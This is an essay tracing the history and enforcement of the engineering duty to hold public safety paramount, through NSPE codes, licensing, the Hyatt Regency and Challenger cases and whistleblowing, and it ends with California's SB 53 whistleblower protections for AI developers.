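# The engineers' duty to hold public safety paramount, as a model for AI developers

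## What the clause says and how the public came first

The codes of ethics of nearly all American engineering societies begin with the rule that engineers shall "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Writers on engineering ethics call this the paramountcy clause. It puts the safety of other people ahead of the wishes of an employer or client when the two conflict. State licensing laws give the rule legal force for some engineers. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would place the same duty on AI developers, the people who design, train, test or deploy AI systems.

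American engineering codes of 1912 and 1914 put the client first or left out the public. The present wording, which holds public safety paramount, spread only in the 1970s.

### The text and what it leaves open

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership society for licensed engineers, puts the clause first among the six "fundamental canons" of its code. The other five require engineers to work only where they are competent, make objective and truthful public statements, act for each employer or client as "faithful agents or trustees", avoid deception, and behave honourably and lawfully. The canons bind individual people. According to a note to the code, only real persons can perform professional services, so an engineer employed by a corporation owes the same duties as one who practises alone.

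In practice, the first canon conflicts mostly with the one requiring engineers to be faithful agents. Weil (2005), in *Engineering Ethics*, describes an engineer who oversees fuel pump testing and whose company orders less of it during a downturn. A faithful agent would carry out the order. An engineer who weighed the two duties against each other might do the same if the savings were large enough. The word "paramount" rules that out, because the engineer owes the company loyalty only up to the point where it endangers the public.

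Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, a teaching text, argue that engineers themselves should want this ranking. If an engineer refuses a dangerous job only as a matter of private conscience, the employer can find another engineer without such qualms. If putting the public first is part of being an engineer, the refusal has a professional basis, and the replacement ought to refuse too. The argument depends on most engineers keeping the rule. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that a code nobody followed would be a "dead letter" and would give no one a professional reason to obey it.

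The NSPE code defines only "sustainable development" and leaves "public", "welfare" and "paramount" undefined. Luegenbiehl and Davis use the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 to show why these gaps matter. On the night before the launch, Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the booster maker Morton Thiokol, joined his engineers in opposing it because they feared that the rings sealing the booster's segments would fail in the cold. His boss then asked him to think like a manager. Lund dropped his objection, a ring failed, and all seven astronauts died. The astronauts worked for Thiokol's client, so it is not obvious that they counted as "the public".

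If "public" means everyone, the clause protects hardly anybody, since few dangers strike a whole population alike. If it means any person at all, the clause forbids aeroplanes, mountain tunnels and chemical plants, all of which put somebody at some risk. Luegenbiehl and Davis take it to mean people whose lack of information, technical knowledge or time to deliberate leaves them exposed to what the engineer does. On that reading, the astronauts were not part of the public with respect to the ice on the boosters, because they knew about it and could have refused to fly, but they were with respect to the O-rings, whose danger they did not know about. Lund could therefore have kept to the clause either by blocking the launch or by insisting that someone tell the crew about the O-rings and let them choose whether to fly. The reading is sensible, but NSPE's code contains nothing like it.

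The clause also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. NSPE allows engineers to approve only documents that conform to "applicable standards", which answers the question where a standard exists, but Thiokol's use of the rings was too new to have one. Weil reports that philosophers have suggested engineers should first meet a threshold of safety and only then trade safety against cost and schedule, as managers do from the start, but someone still has to set the threshold. According to the encyclopedia article *Engineering Ethics: Overview*, engineers tend to multiply the probability of a harm by its size and accept the risk when the benefits are greater. Representatives of the public tend to care more about whether the people at risk have consented and whether risks and benefits are distributed fairly.

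The engineer Samuel Florman doubted that engineers should settle such questions. He argued that engineers have no more right to choose how technology is used than soldiers have to choose between war and peace. The usual reply is that engineers need not decide alone, but that nobody can decide well without their knowledge. Florman's objection is strongest against the word "welfare", which could cover almost any public question, and much weaker against "safety", since he agreed that engineers must be careful and reliable.

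### From the client first to the public first

In 1877 Gabriel Leverich, secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), proposed a resolution declaring it "unprofessional" for engineers to carry on with work after their employers had overruled them in matters of serious risk to life and property. ASCE's board turned it down. Tara Hoke, the society's general counsel, recounted in 2007 that the directors regarded conduct as a matter of personal honour and thought the resolution needless at best and insulting at worst.

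The first codes came a generation later, and Luegenbiehl and Davis reprint several of them. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers directed its members to treat protecting a client's or employer's interests as their "first professional obligation". Their duties to the public were largely to help it understand engineering. Members also had to make every effort to remedy dangerous defects and to point them out to the client or employer, but the code named nobody else they could turn to. ASCE's 1914 code had six articles on dealings with clients and fellow engineers, including a ban on underbidding a colleague, and none on the public.

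Engineers were using the word "paramount" fifty years before the great change, which the *Overview* article dates to 1974. In 1924 the American Association of Engineers, which hoped to bring all engineers into one body, called the duty to the public welfare "paramount to all other obligations". In the same part of its code, on relations with the public, the association warned engineers against competing on price. Luegenbiehl and Davis judge that these early attempts at a common code achieved little.

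A common code did take hold after the Second World War, but its wording was weaker. The Engineers' Council for Professional Development (ECPD), a joint body of US engineering societies, sponsored a set of canons that NSPE's board approved in 1946 and that all eight major societies adopted or assented to in 1947. The foreword, which the course provider PDHengineer reproduces, made it the engineer's duty to "interest himself in public welfare". The canons required "due regard" for safety. Under that wording, an engineer could consider safety and still decide for the client, which a duty to put safety first would not allow.

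NSPE first put the stronger language into a pledge. The Engineers' Creed, adopted in June 1954, commits the engineer to place "the public welfare above all other considerations". In July 1964 the society replaced the ECPD canons with its own code, which very probably contained both kinds of wording from the start. Section 2 required "proper regard" for the safety, health and welfare of the public, and section 2(a) read, "He will regard his duty to the public welfare as paramount." *Public Welfare* quotes both passages. It is a 1976 opinion of NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes advice on how the code applies to particular cases. The board read the passages together and concluded that protecting the public was the engineer's paramount duty. The evidence for the 1964 date is that the board also quoted a 1967 opinion relying on both passages, and NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics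 for Engineers*, a dated list of amendments, shows no change to section 2 between 1964 and 1967.

The ECPD's 1974 revision moved this existing ranking into the opening line of a model code that other societies then copied. ASCE's board endorsed a draft with the new first canon in April 1975 and adopted the finished code on 25 September 1976. The spread was almost complete, but a 2019 comparison of codes by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) shows the Institute of Transportation Engineers still using "due regard".

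NSPE's own change to the present wording is harder to date because the society's list of amendments omits it. The change probably came in January 1981, when the list shows that the board adopted a "new code format". This date is inferred from the section numbers. Amendments up to that month have old numbers such as 11(e), while those of July 1981 have numbers such as III(6)(c), which fit the three-part layout of today's code. Luegenbiehl and Davis found the clause in the version of January 1987. An article in NSPE's magazine dates the code "as we know it today" to 1964, which is right for the document as a whole but misleading for its first canon.

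### Why the societies rewrote their codes

The fullest account concerns the civil engineers and begins with antitrust law. In the early 1970s, according to a 2011 column by Hoke, the US Department of Justice told ASCE that its rule against price competition was illegal. ASCE agreed to drop the rule and appointed a committee to review the rest of the code. That committee and a standing committee found that the code suited consulting engineers better than the membership at large, consisted of prohibitions, and did not mention the public welfare, which the committee members considered an engineer's primary concern. In 1975 the Department of Justice announced that it would sue over three more canons, and Arizona's attorney general objected to four provisions under state law.

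Many engineers also wanted ASCE to strengthen its code in response to a scandal. Spiro Agnew had resigned as US vice-president during a grand jury investigation of kickbacks on an engineering contract.

The evidence suggests that ASCE put the public first because of lawyers, scandal and the beliefs of its committee members, rather than because of disasters. Hoke's account of ASCE's deliberations doesn't mention the Ford Pinto or the 1974 crash of a DC-10 airliner near Paris. The *Overview* article mentions both, but to explain why engineering ethics grew into an academic subject. The ECPD's reasons are less clear, since it had already finished its draft when ASCE's committees approached it.

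In April 1976 ASCE's Committee on Professional Conduct, which handled disciplinary cases, warned that the proposed code was full of ambiguous phrases and would be difficult to enforce. It added that it could not have investigated a number of its past and current cases under the new canons. The board adopted the code anyway. The committee had a point, because a member can tell whether he has underbid a colleague, and a tribunal can prove it, but both have to argue about what "hold paramount" requires.

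### The bidding ban before the Supreme Court

Unlike ASCE, which had given way, NSPE fought the government. Section 11(c) of its 1964 code forbade members to give a client price information that would allow a comparison before the client had chosen an engineer. The client chose an engineer on reputation, negotiated a fee, and could approach another only if the talks failed. In 1972 the government sued NSPE under the Sherman Act, the federal law against agreements that restrain trade.

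NSPE argued that the ban protected the public. Careful design is expensive, it said, and a wasteful structure is cheaper to design than an efficient one. Engineers who had to compete on price would therefore bid low and skimp on the work. Contracts would go to the lowest bidder regardless of skill, and public health and safety would suffer. NSPE's *Brief for Petitioner* (1977) maintained that the principle applied only where public safety was directly at risk. It also pointed to the Brooks Act, under which federal agencies choose engineers for their competence and negotiate the price afterwards. NSPE explained its decision to contest the case by citing its own code, which requires engineers to point out the consequences when a nontechnical authority overrules their judgment.

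All eight justices who took part in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) agreed that the ban was illegal. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, applied the antitrust Rule of Reason. Under this rule, a court considers only whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition, even if there are other reasonable arguments for the restraint. NSPE's ban prevented all customers from comparing prices, however simple the project or expert the customer. The safety argument confirmed that the ban suppressed competition, because the ban could protect quality in the way NSPE described only if it kept fees up.

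Stevens did not deny that price competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective work. But Congress had already decided in favour of competition, he reasoned, and a court could not reopen that decision one industry at a time. The danger of bad engineering did not justify an exception, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also do serious harm, and exempting everything dangerous would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". On this reasoning, the trial court did not need to decide whether bidding led to unsafe work, and it had made no finding on the question.

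Under the ruling, an individual engineer may still decline to bid, and a client may still care more about quality than price. A professional society may adopt ethical norms that regulate and promote competition, and it may forbid deception. The U.S. Supreme Court said NSPE could ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule aimed at deceptively low bids. In a footnote, Stevens added that courts had upheld marketing restraints related to a product's safety, provided that the restraints had no anticompetitive effect and the seller's main purpose was to protect the public or itself from harm or liability. NSPE also remained free to lobby, and Stevens observed that arguments for exempting a particular industry should be made to Congress. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) describes the Court as directing professions to pursue safety through regulatory standards or qualifications.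 That goes somewhat further than the opinion, which doesn't prescribe an alternative to the method it rules out.

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, found the ban "grossly overbroad" but thought the majority's test too strict. A medical association's minimum standards of competence, for example, may reduce competition by limiting the number of doctors, but may also matter to the proper ordering of the profession. Blackmun was not sure that such rules would survive if courts considered only their effect on competition. Chief Justice Burger objected to the part of the judgment that forbade NSPE to state in its published ethics that competitive bidding is unethical, which he regarded as a violation of free speech.

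The government had never challenged the duty to put the public first, and the judgment did not affect it. NSPE deleted section 11(c) in July 1978. According to NSPE (2026), the society also gave up its restrictions on truthful advertisements in 1993, when it settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court relied on the 1978 decision again in 2021, when it struck down limits on education-related compensation for college athletes and rejected the argument that those limits were essential to amateur sport.

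## How licensing enforces the duty and whom it leaves out

NSPE can enforce its code only against its own members, and its heaviest penalty is expulsion. An expelled member can still work as an engineer, but an engineer who loses a state licence can no longer do work in that state that requires one. Schwartz (2017), in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*, gives misuse of a seal as an example of conduct that can lead to both expulsion and loss of a licence.

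The states give the duty its legal force. Wyoming passed the first engineering licensing law in 1907, and every state, the District of Columbia and four territories now have one. Licensing boards adopt their own rules of conduct, and NCEES, the council of these boards, writes templates for those rules. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022) require licensees to recognise as their "first and foremost responsibility" the duty "to safeguard the health, safety, and welfare of the public". The wording is close to NSPE's, but a board enforces its own rule and need not follow the society's. Iowa's board, for example, will consider the ethical standards of bodies such as NSPE but does not have to apply them (Iowa Administrative Code, 2024).

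### From licence to sanction

NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), the companion template for legislatures, forbids anyone to practise engineering without a licence unless the law exempts them. Its broad definition of practice covers the design of buildings, machines, products and systems that could affect public safety. To become a professional engineer (PE), a candidate must normally earn an accredited engineering degree, pass an exam on the fundamentals, gain four years of increasingly responsible experience and pass a second exam on engineering practice. A doctorate can reduce the required experience to two years. The candidate must also be of good character and supply five references.

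A licensed engineer may then obtain a seal, a stamp bearing the engineer's name and licence number. Under NCEES's rules, the engineer must sign, date and seal every final drawing, specification, report or calculation that goes to a client or public agency. By sealing a document, the engineer certifies that they did the work or had "responsible charge" of it, which the model law defines as "direct control and personal supervision".

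The rules set four tests for meeting that definition. The client must have requested the work from the engineer or the engineer's firm. The engineer must have supervised the work and contributed to it before it was completed, reviewed the final version, and had and used the authority to make any necessary changes. An engineer who receives a finished drawing from a stranger, looks it over and stamps it fails these tests, even if the drawing is good.

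Anyone may file a written complaint against a licensed engineer. The licensing board or an investigative committee decides whether the facts justify charges, and the board can subpoena witnesses and records. The engineer gets at least 30 days' notice of the hearing and may bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. Board members who investigated the case cannot vote on it. If a majority upholds the charges, the board can reprimand or fine the engineer, impose probation, or suspend or revoke the licence. The engineer can then appeal to a court.

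NCEES's grounds for discipline include negligence, incompetence, sealing other people's work and breaking any of the board's rules. The last of these makes the duty to the public enforceable. A charge of failing to put the public first would still be hard to prove, for much the same reason ASCE's disciplinary committee gave when it objected to the society's new canons in 1976. In the Hyatt Regency case, Missouri's board relied on gross negligence and misconduct instead.

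### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981 two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a lobby where some 1,500 to 2,000 people had gathered. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, Judge Smith (1988) explained for the Missouri Court of Appeals what had gone wrong and who was accountable.

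The walkways crossed the hotel's atrium at the second and fourth floors, one directly above the other. In the original design, six steel rods hung from the roof and ran down through both walkways, and each walkway rested on its own connections to the rods. If each walkway put a load P on each of its connections, a fourth-floor connection had to bear P. The rod above it carried 2P, because both walkways hung from it.

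The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, ran into manufacturing problems and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the upper walkway from the roof and another to hang the lower walkway from the upper one. The load on the upper rods stayed at 2P, but the fourth-floor connections now had to hold up the lower walkway as well as the upper one, so the load on each connection doubled from P to 2P. If any one of these connections gave way, the whole walkway would fall. The National Bureau of Standards found that the connections had 60 per cent of the capacity required by the city's building code as first designed, and 31 per cent as built.

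Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, approved the change without doing the calculations needed to check it. When a technician at his firm, G.C.E. International, asked about the second set of rods, Duncan said the new arrangement was "basically the same" as the old. He also assured the architect that it was safe. Nobody had properly designed the original connection either. Duncan said he had meant the fabricator, Havens, to design it, but his drawings made it look as though he had done so himself, and Havens worked from them.

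G.C.E. had another chance to find the mistake. After the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner and architect had the firm recheck the atrium's design for an extra fee. The firm reported that the suspended walkways were satisfactory, though it had checked only the roof steel.

Jack Gillum, G.C.E.'s president, had put his seal on the structural drawings. The board filed its complaint in February 1984, and a state commission heard evidence for 27 days. The commission found both engineers grossly negligent, by which it meant "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The board then revoked their licences and the firm's certificate. The Court of Appeals upheld all three revocations but struck out a finding of misconduct against Gillum over the atrium review, because the board had never charged him with it.

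Gillum had argued that he could not be held responsible for drawings that Havens's staff made after he sealed his own, since he had no authority over that staff. He and Duncan also said that engineers customarily left such connections to fabricators. Smith rejected both arguments. Missouri's statute made the owner of a seal responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaimed particular documents in writing, and Gillum had disclaimed nothing. Custom could not override the statute. Gillum's claim that he lacked authority was also factually weak, because G.C.E. had to review and approve the fabricator's drawings and could have rejected them.

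The court added that the engineers would have been open to discipline even if the walkways had never fallen. Someone who sues for damages must prove that negligence caused an injury, but a licensing board exists to protect the public and needs to prove only a breach of duty. In principle, it can therefore act on a dangerous design before anyone is hurt, though Missouri's board acted two and a half years after the collapse. The board did not have to show that the engineers had put their client ahead of the public, and Smith's opinion rests on the licensing statute without citing the NSPE code. The seal did not prevent the disaster, but it made clear afterwards who was responsible.

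### The industrial exemption

The board could not discipline Havens's own staff, because Missouri let full-time employees of manufacturers do engineering work without a licence if it related to their employer's products. Smith counted this exemption against Duncan and Gillum, reasoning that the legislature could not have meant to excuse licensed engineers for decisions made by people whom no board could discipline.

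Most states have a provision of this kind, known as an industrial exemption. *Emergency Response* (Boykin, 2019), an article in NSPE's magazine, reported that 53 states and territories allowed exemptions in some form and that 16 states exempted public utilities. Other exemptions cover engineers who work for the federal government, a state government, or a manufacturer or other business. The 53 figure also includes laws that exempt people working under a licensed engineer, which is a much smaller gap because a licensed person still takes responsibility for the work.

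The licensing exemptions date from about 1940, according to the engineer Stuart Walesh, who argues against them in Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (2022). Companies campaigned for them on the understanding that the employer, not the individual engineer, would be liable for mistakes. By 2022, Arkansas and Oklahoma were the only states without an exemption.

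An engineer who could lose a licence has a reason to object to an unsafe product even when the company would save money by doing nothing. There is also a reasonable case for leaving safety to employers, because a company that has to pay for the harm its products do has a motive to make them safe, and it can usually pay far more than an engineer can. But Walesh argues that compensation comes too late for the dead, and liability deters a company only when it expects the claims to cost more than the repair. In his account, Ford's engineers and managers learned that $11 a car would remove the risk of explosion from the Pinto's badly placed fuel tank, and decided that settling claims would cost less.

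Other regulation may still apply to exempt work. The designers of an airliner don't need a state licence, for example, but the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify the aircraft. The exemption removes personal accountability to a board. An exempt engineer can join NSPE and accept its code, but if that engineer breaks it, the board has no licence to revoke.

An NSPE task force, whose 2018 report Boykin summarises, concluded that unlicensed engineers do the "overwhelming majority" of American engineering. The exact percentage of engineers who are licensed cannot be calculated from NCEES's counts, which exclude unlicensed engineers. NCEES (2025) recorded 1,021,124 engineering licences, but many engineers hold licences in several states. Counting only licences that engineers hold where they live gives 537,991. That is still too high, because 12 jurisdictions do not separate residents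 from non-residents and the total includes all their licensees. Excluding those jurisdictions gives about 364,000, so the number of licensed engineers is probably between these two figures.

### The Merrimack Valley explosions

On 13 September 2018, gas explosions and fires in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts killed one person, injured at least 28, damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes.

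The utility, Columbia Gas, was replacing old cast-iron mains in a low-pressure network. *After Tragedy, Calls To End License Exemption* (Hamilton, 2019) explains that 14 regulators reduced the pressure of the incoming gas from about 75 pounds per square inch to about half a pound, adjusting the flow according to the pressure in sensing lines. Some of these lines were still attached to a cast-iron main when contractors disconnected it. As the pressure in the abandoned main fell, the regulators opened to compensate and let far too much gas into the pipes still in use. A monitoring centre in Ohio received two high-pressure alarms but could not control the regulators.

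A field engineer at the company had drawn up the plans without consulting the drawings that showed the sensing lines, and knew little about what would happen if the lines stopped working. The engineer had no licence, and neither state law nor company policy required a licensed engineer to prepare or review the plans.

In November 2018 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the accident, recommended that Massachusetts end its exemption for public utilities and require a licensed engineer's seal on their drawings. On 31 December Governor Charlie Baker signed a law requiring a licensed engineer to approve plans for building, operating and maintaining natural gas infrastructure. According to Boykin, the law took effect immediately but covered only gas, while the NTSB's recommendation covered all public utility work. Walesh reported in Machine Design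 that the agency later urged 30 states to drop the exemption, and that several had done so or were considering it.

The evidence does not show that a seal alone would have prevented the explosions. According to NCEES's *NTSB report on gas explosion emphasizes role of engineering licensure*, the NTSB concluded that the company would "probably" have noticed the missing sensing lines if it had put the plans through a full review by every department and had a licensed engineer approve or seal them. The finding does not separate the effects of these two steps. The departmental review might well have been enough, since it needed only one person who knew where the sensing lines ran. A licensed engineer who was unfamiliar with the lines could have missed the problem, although the rules forbid engineers to seal work outside their competence. An engineer can also approve plans without checking them,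 as Gillum did when he sealed the Hyatt drawings.

NSPE does not claim that licensing prevents every accident. Hamilton, who managed the society's government relations, compares a licence to a seat belt, which improves the odds without guaranteeing anything. The comparison overstates the evidence for licensing, because its supporters have nothing like the crash statistics that show how much seat belts help. Walesh, who wants the exemptions abolished, admits in Machine Design that nobody has produced data showing that they lead to more deaths and injuries. He relies on professional judgement and a list of disasters at exempt organisations, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Such a list cannot settle the question, because if unlicensed engineers do most engineering work, most disasters will happen on their projects even if licensing makes no difference. A better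 test would compare accident rates for similar work, such as gas projects in states that exempt utilities and states that don't.

### The attempt to license software engineers

Software engineering offered a chance to extend licensing. In 1993 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) began a joint effort to make software engineering a profession. Texas went further by licensing software engineers, and issued its first such licence to Donald Bagert in 1998.

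ACM left the joint committee in May 1999 because the committee supported Texas's licensing of software engineers. ACM argued that knowledge and practice in software engineering were too immature to justify a licence, and that a licence would give false assurance of a person's competence even if the field matured. Other critics objected that the examinations tested calculus, physics and chemistry that most programmers never use. Many programmers had studied computer science outside an engineering school and would probably have failed.

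ACM's first objection might weaken as the field matures, but its second would not. In the Hyatt case, investigators could calculate the strength of a connection and compare it with a figure in a building code. If ACM was right about the state of the field in 1999, a board judging a failed program would have had no measure that definite. The second objection applies to other engineers as well, since Duncan and Gillum both held licences. A licence shows that someone once met a minimum standard and gives a board something to revoke, but it cannot show that the person checked a particular design.

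IEEE continued to support treating software as a branch of engineering, but few people wanted the licence. Texas had issued only 44 by May 2002. NCEES introduced a national software engineering examination in April 2013, developed with the IEEE Computer Society, and dropped it in April 2019 because too few candidates took it. The industrial exemption probably explains much of the low demand, since a programmer employed by a company could usually do the same job without a licence. The experience requirement can't have helped either, because NCEES's rules expect candidates to train under a licensed engineer or explain why they did not, and software had hardly any licensed engineers.

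## What engineers must do when they are overruled

Licensing boards mostly judge engineers for their own mistakes, but the NSPE code also covers engineers whose correct analysis is rejected. Under rule II.1.a, engineers whose judgment is "overruled under circumstances that endanger life or property" must notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate".

The duty to go outside the company is newer than the duty to object. Under the canons that NSPE applied before 1964, an engineer overruled by "non-technical authority" was to explain the likely consequences, and to point out dangerous conditions to whoever was responsible for them. The 1964 code added a duty to notify "the proper authority". Today's rule no longer mentions nontechnical authority, so it applies even when another engineer overrules the first. But it mentions only life and property, whereas a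 version in force after 1982 applied whenever the public's "safety, health, property or welfare" was in danger.

NSPE's rule II.1.c requires engineers to keep what they learn on a job confidential unless the client or employer agrees to its release, with an exception for disclosures "authorized or required by law or this Code". A report required by rule II.1.a falls within that exception, so the two NSPE rules don't conflict. The exception doesn't release the engineer from a nondisclosure agreement, which is a matter for the courts.

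### How the Board of Ethical Review draws the line

Rule II.1.a doesn't specify which authority is appropriate, how certain the engineer must be or how long to wait. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review (BER) has answered some of these questions in opinions on particular cases. The opinions are advisory, and a licensing board can disagree with them. But the template rules that NCEES writes for licensing boards contain a very similar duty to notify, so a licensed engineer who keeps quiet may risk discipline by a licensing board as well as NSPE's disapproval.

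In Case 76-4, a state pollution authority gave the XYZ Corporation 60 days to apply for a permit to discharge factory waste into a body of water. XYZ hired a consultant, Engineer Doe, to help show that the water would still meet the legal standard. Doe found that it would not, and that correcting the problem would be very costly. He told the company this before writing a report. XYZ paid him in full, ended the contract and told him not to write one. Doe then learned that the authority had called a public hearing and that XYZ had presented data to show that its discharge met the standard.

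NSPE's board concluded that Doe had to report his findings to the authority. He had served his client, XYZ, properly by warning it, and the board presumed that XYZ was entitled to end the contract. The hearing changed his situation because the authority now had evidence that Doe had reason to think was wrong. The board presumed that a breach of the legal minimum would harm public health. It then applied a section of the 1964 code that required engineers to notify the authorities if a client insisted on unsafe plans or specifications, and it read "plans and specifications" to include all engineering documents. On confidentiality, the board held that a warning about the danger would not disclose XYZ's technical processes or business affairs.

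The opinion is weakest on confidentiality, since what a company's own consultant discovers about its waste looks very much like a business affair. The board addressed the conflict between confidentiality and public safety more directly in Case 89-7. An engineer had agreed to keep his report on a 60-year-old apartment building confidential. The owner told him about electrical and mechanical defects that violated the building code and could have injured the tenants. The engineer warned the owner and mentioned the conversation briefly in his report, but told nobody else. The board found his silence unethical. NSPE's *Duty To Report Violation*, a later opinion, quotes the board's reasoning that confidentiality is a significant obligation but that "matters of public health and safety must take precedence".

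In Case 82-5, an engineer at a large defence contractor reviewed subcontractors' plans and urged his managers to reject one firm's work, which he said would cause excessive cost and delay. They refused. After both sides exchanged more memoranda, management put a critical note in his file, placed him on three months' probation and warned him that he could lose his job. He asked the board whether he had a duty, or a right, to keep pressing the matter or to report it.

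NSPE's board answered that he had a right to do so "as a matter of personal conscience" but no obligation. The board thought it would be too narrow to dismiss the case because nobody was in danger, since large public expenditures affect the public's "welfare". But it did not declare a general duty to campaign inside the company or take the dispute to the public. The code required engineers to withdraw and report only when circumstances endangered "the public health, safety, and welfare".

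That reasoning isn't quite consistent. If wasting public money affects welfare, and a danger to welfare triggers the duty to report, the engineer should have had a duty to report the waste. In practice, the board seems to have reserved the duty for physical danger and left other harms to the engineer's conscience. This limit makes the duty easier to apply and partly addresses Samuel Florman's worry that engineers would claim authority over every public question.

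The board has expected a lot of engineers when people are in danger. In one opinion, reproduced in TU Delft's *NSPE Verdict*, a city engineer had warned the city administrator and some city council members about contamination of the water supply. They did nothing, and she gave up responsibility for the plant. The board held that she should have gone to state officials once she was reasonably certain that the city officials would not act and judged that the public was probably in danger. Its reason was that the people she had told were the ones disregarding the law. It wrote that her inaction seemed to make her an "accessory".

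The board has also told an engineer to hold back. In Case 97-13, an engineer hired to look for pavement damage on a bridge noticed a defect in a wall. A police car had earlier broken through that wall, and the officer had died. The engineer suspected that the defect had contributed to the accident, but he had made only a visual inspection, and nothing showed that he was an expert in structures. The board said he was right to tell his client about his suspicion and to leave it out of his final report. He still had to check that the public agency followed up, and he should consider going further only if it did not.

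An engineer who follows all this advice may still be fired. In a more recent opinion, a quality control engineer at a boiler manufacturer rejected a shipment of valves and switches because his tests had shown they could be unsafe. His supervisor, also a professional engineer, overruled him, then fired him for insubordination when the engineer went to senior management. The engineer then contacted a federal agency. NSPE's board found his report justified and the supervisor's conduct unethical, but it had no power to reinstate him.

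### The Challenger launch

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how hard the rule can be to follow at short notice. Thiokol's engineers had little data to support their unanimous recommendation against launching. The sealing rings had eroded most on the coldest earlier flights, but almost nobody had tested them below 40°F, so the engineers had to extrapolate. According to Luegenbiehl and Davis, managers at the Space Center were "appalled" by the evidence behind the recommendation. They wanted to launch but would not without Thiokol's approval, and they urged Jerald Mason, Robert Lund's boss, to reconsider. Mason looked at the evidence again and decided the rings should hold. Another vice-president, Joseph Kilminster, was ready to sign the approval if Lund agreed.

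Lund's agreement removed the last obstacle. Rule II.1.a hardly applies to him, because Mason persuaded him to withdraw his own objection rather than overruling him. The paramountcy clause itself governs an engineer who gives way like this. Management did overrule the engineers below Lund. They had already done what the first half of the rule requires, since their employer and the client's managers knew their view.

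It is much less clear which "other authority" they should have told. No outside regulator licensed shuttle launches. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that the engineers had opposed it. Those officials could have stopped the launch, and the opinion on the city engineer suggests that an engineer who has been overruled should go past the people who refused to listen. But the Thiokol engineers had one night to reach them, and would have had to bypass their own managers and the NASA managers they normally dealt with. A designated person at NASA who had to hear any contractor's safety objection before a launch would have helped them more than a general duty to notify.

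### The BART dismissals

Three engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the railway then under construction around San Francisco, had more time and went further. Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder doubted that the automatic train control system was safe or that BART was testing it adequately. Their managers did not act on their concerns, so they approached members of BART's board of directors, and the dispute became public. The directors sided with management, and BART dismissed all three engineers in March 1972.

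That October, about three weeks after the first trains ran, a fault in the control equipment made a train speed up when it should have slowed down. The train ran off the end of the track at Fremont and injured several people. The accident confirmed the engineers' central worry about the automatic controls, though it does not prove they were right about everything. They had done less than the BER would later ask of the city engineer, because the directors they approached were still part of their employer.

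The engineers sued. In a 1975 brief to the court, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) argued that every engineer's employment contract contains an implied term that the engineer will protect public safety. An employer who dismisses an engineer wholly or largely for doing so, the IEEE said, therefore breaks the contract.

This argument was ambitious because American employers could normally dismiss staff for almost any reason, and the IEEE was asking the court to limit that power on the basis of a professional duty. The limit would have covered engineers without a licence, including those working under the industrial exemption. The main difficulty is that courts imply terms to fill gaps in a contract, so an employer might have avoided this one by writing the opposite into the agreement. The court never ruled on the argument, because the engineers settled before trial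 for a reported $75,000, less than a tenth of what they had claimed. Their case was weaker because they had at first denied to their managers that they were involved in the disclosures.

### Whistleblower law for AI developers

AI developers have faced the same problem. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

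California responded with SB 53, which became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", the companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, these companies may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent the report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The report can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not to the press.

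Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The Merrimack Valley explosions, which killed one person and injured at least 28, would not have met the casualty threshold.

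SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors are not covered, even though companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An earlier draft of the bill protected them, but a California Assembly analysis lists their removal among the amendments.

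Every employee does have protection for reporting a breach of the law, and that now includes breaches of the requirements SB 53 created. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and share the reports with directors each quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation need only show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI reasonably considers too small to deter a company with that much revenue.

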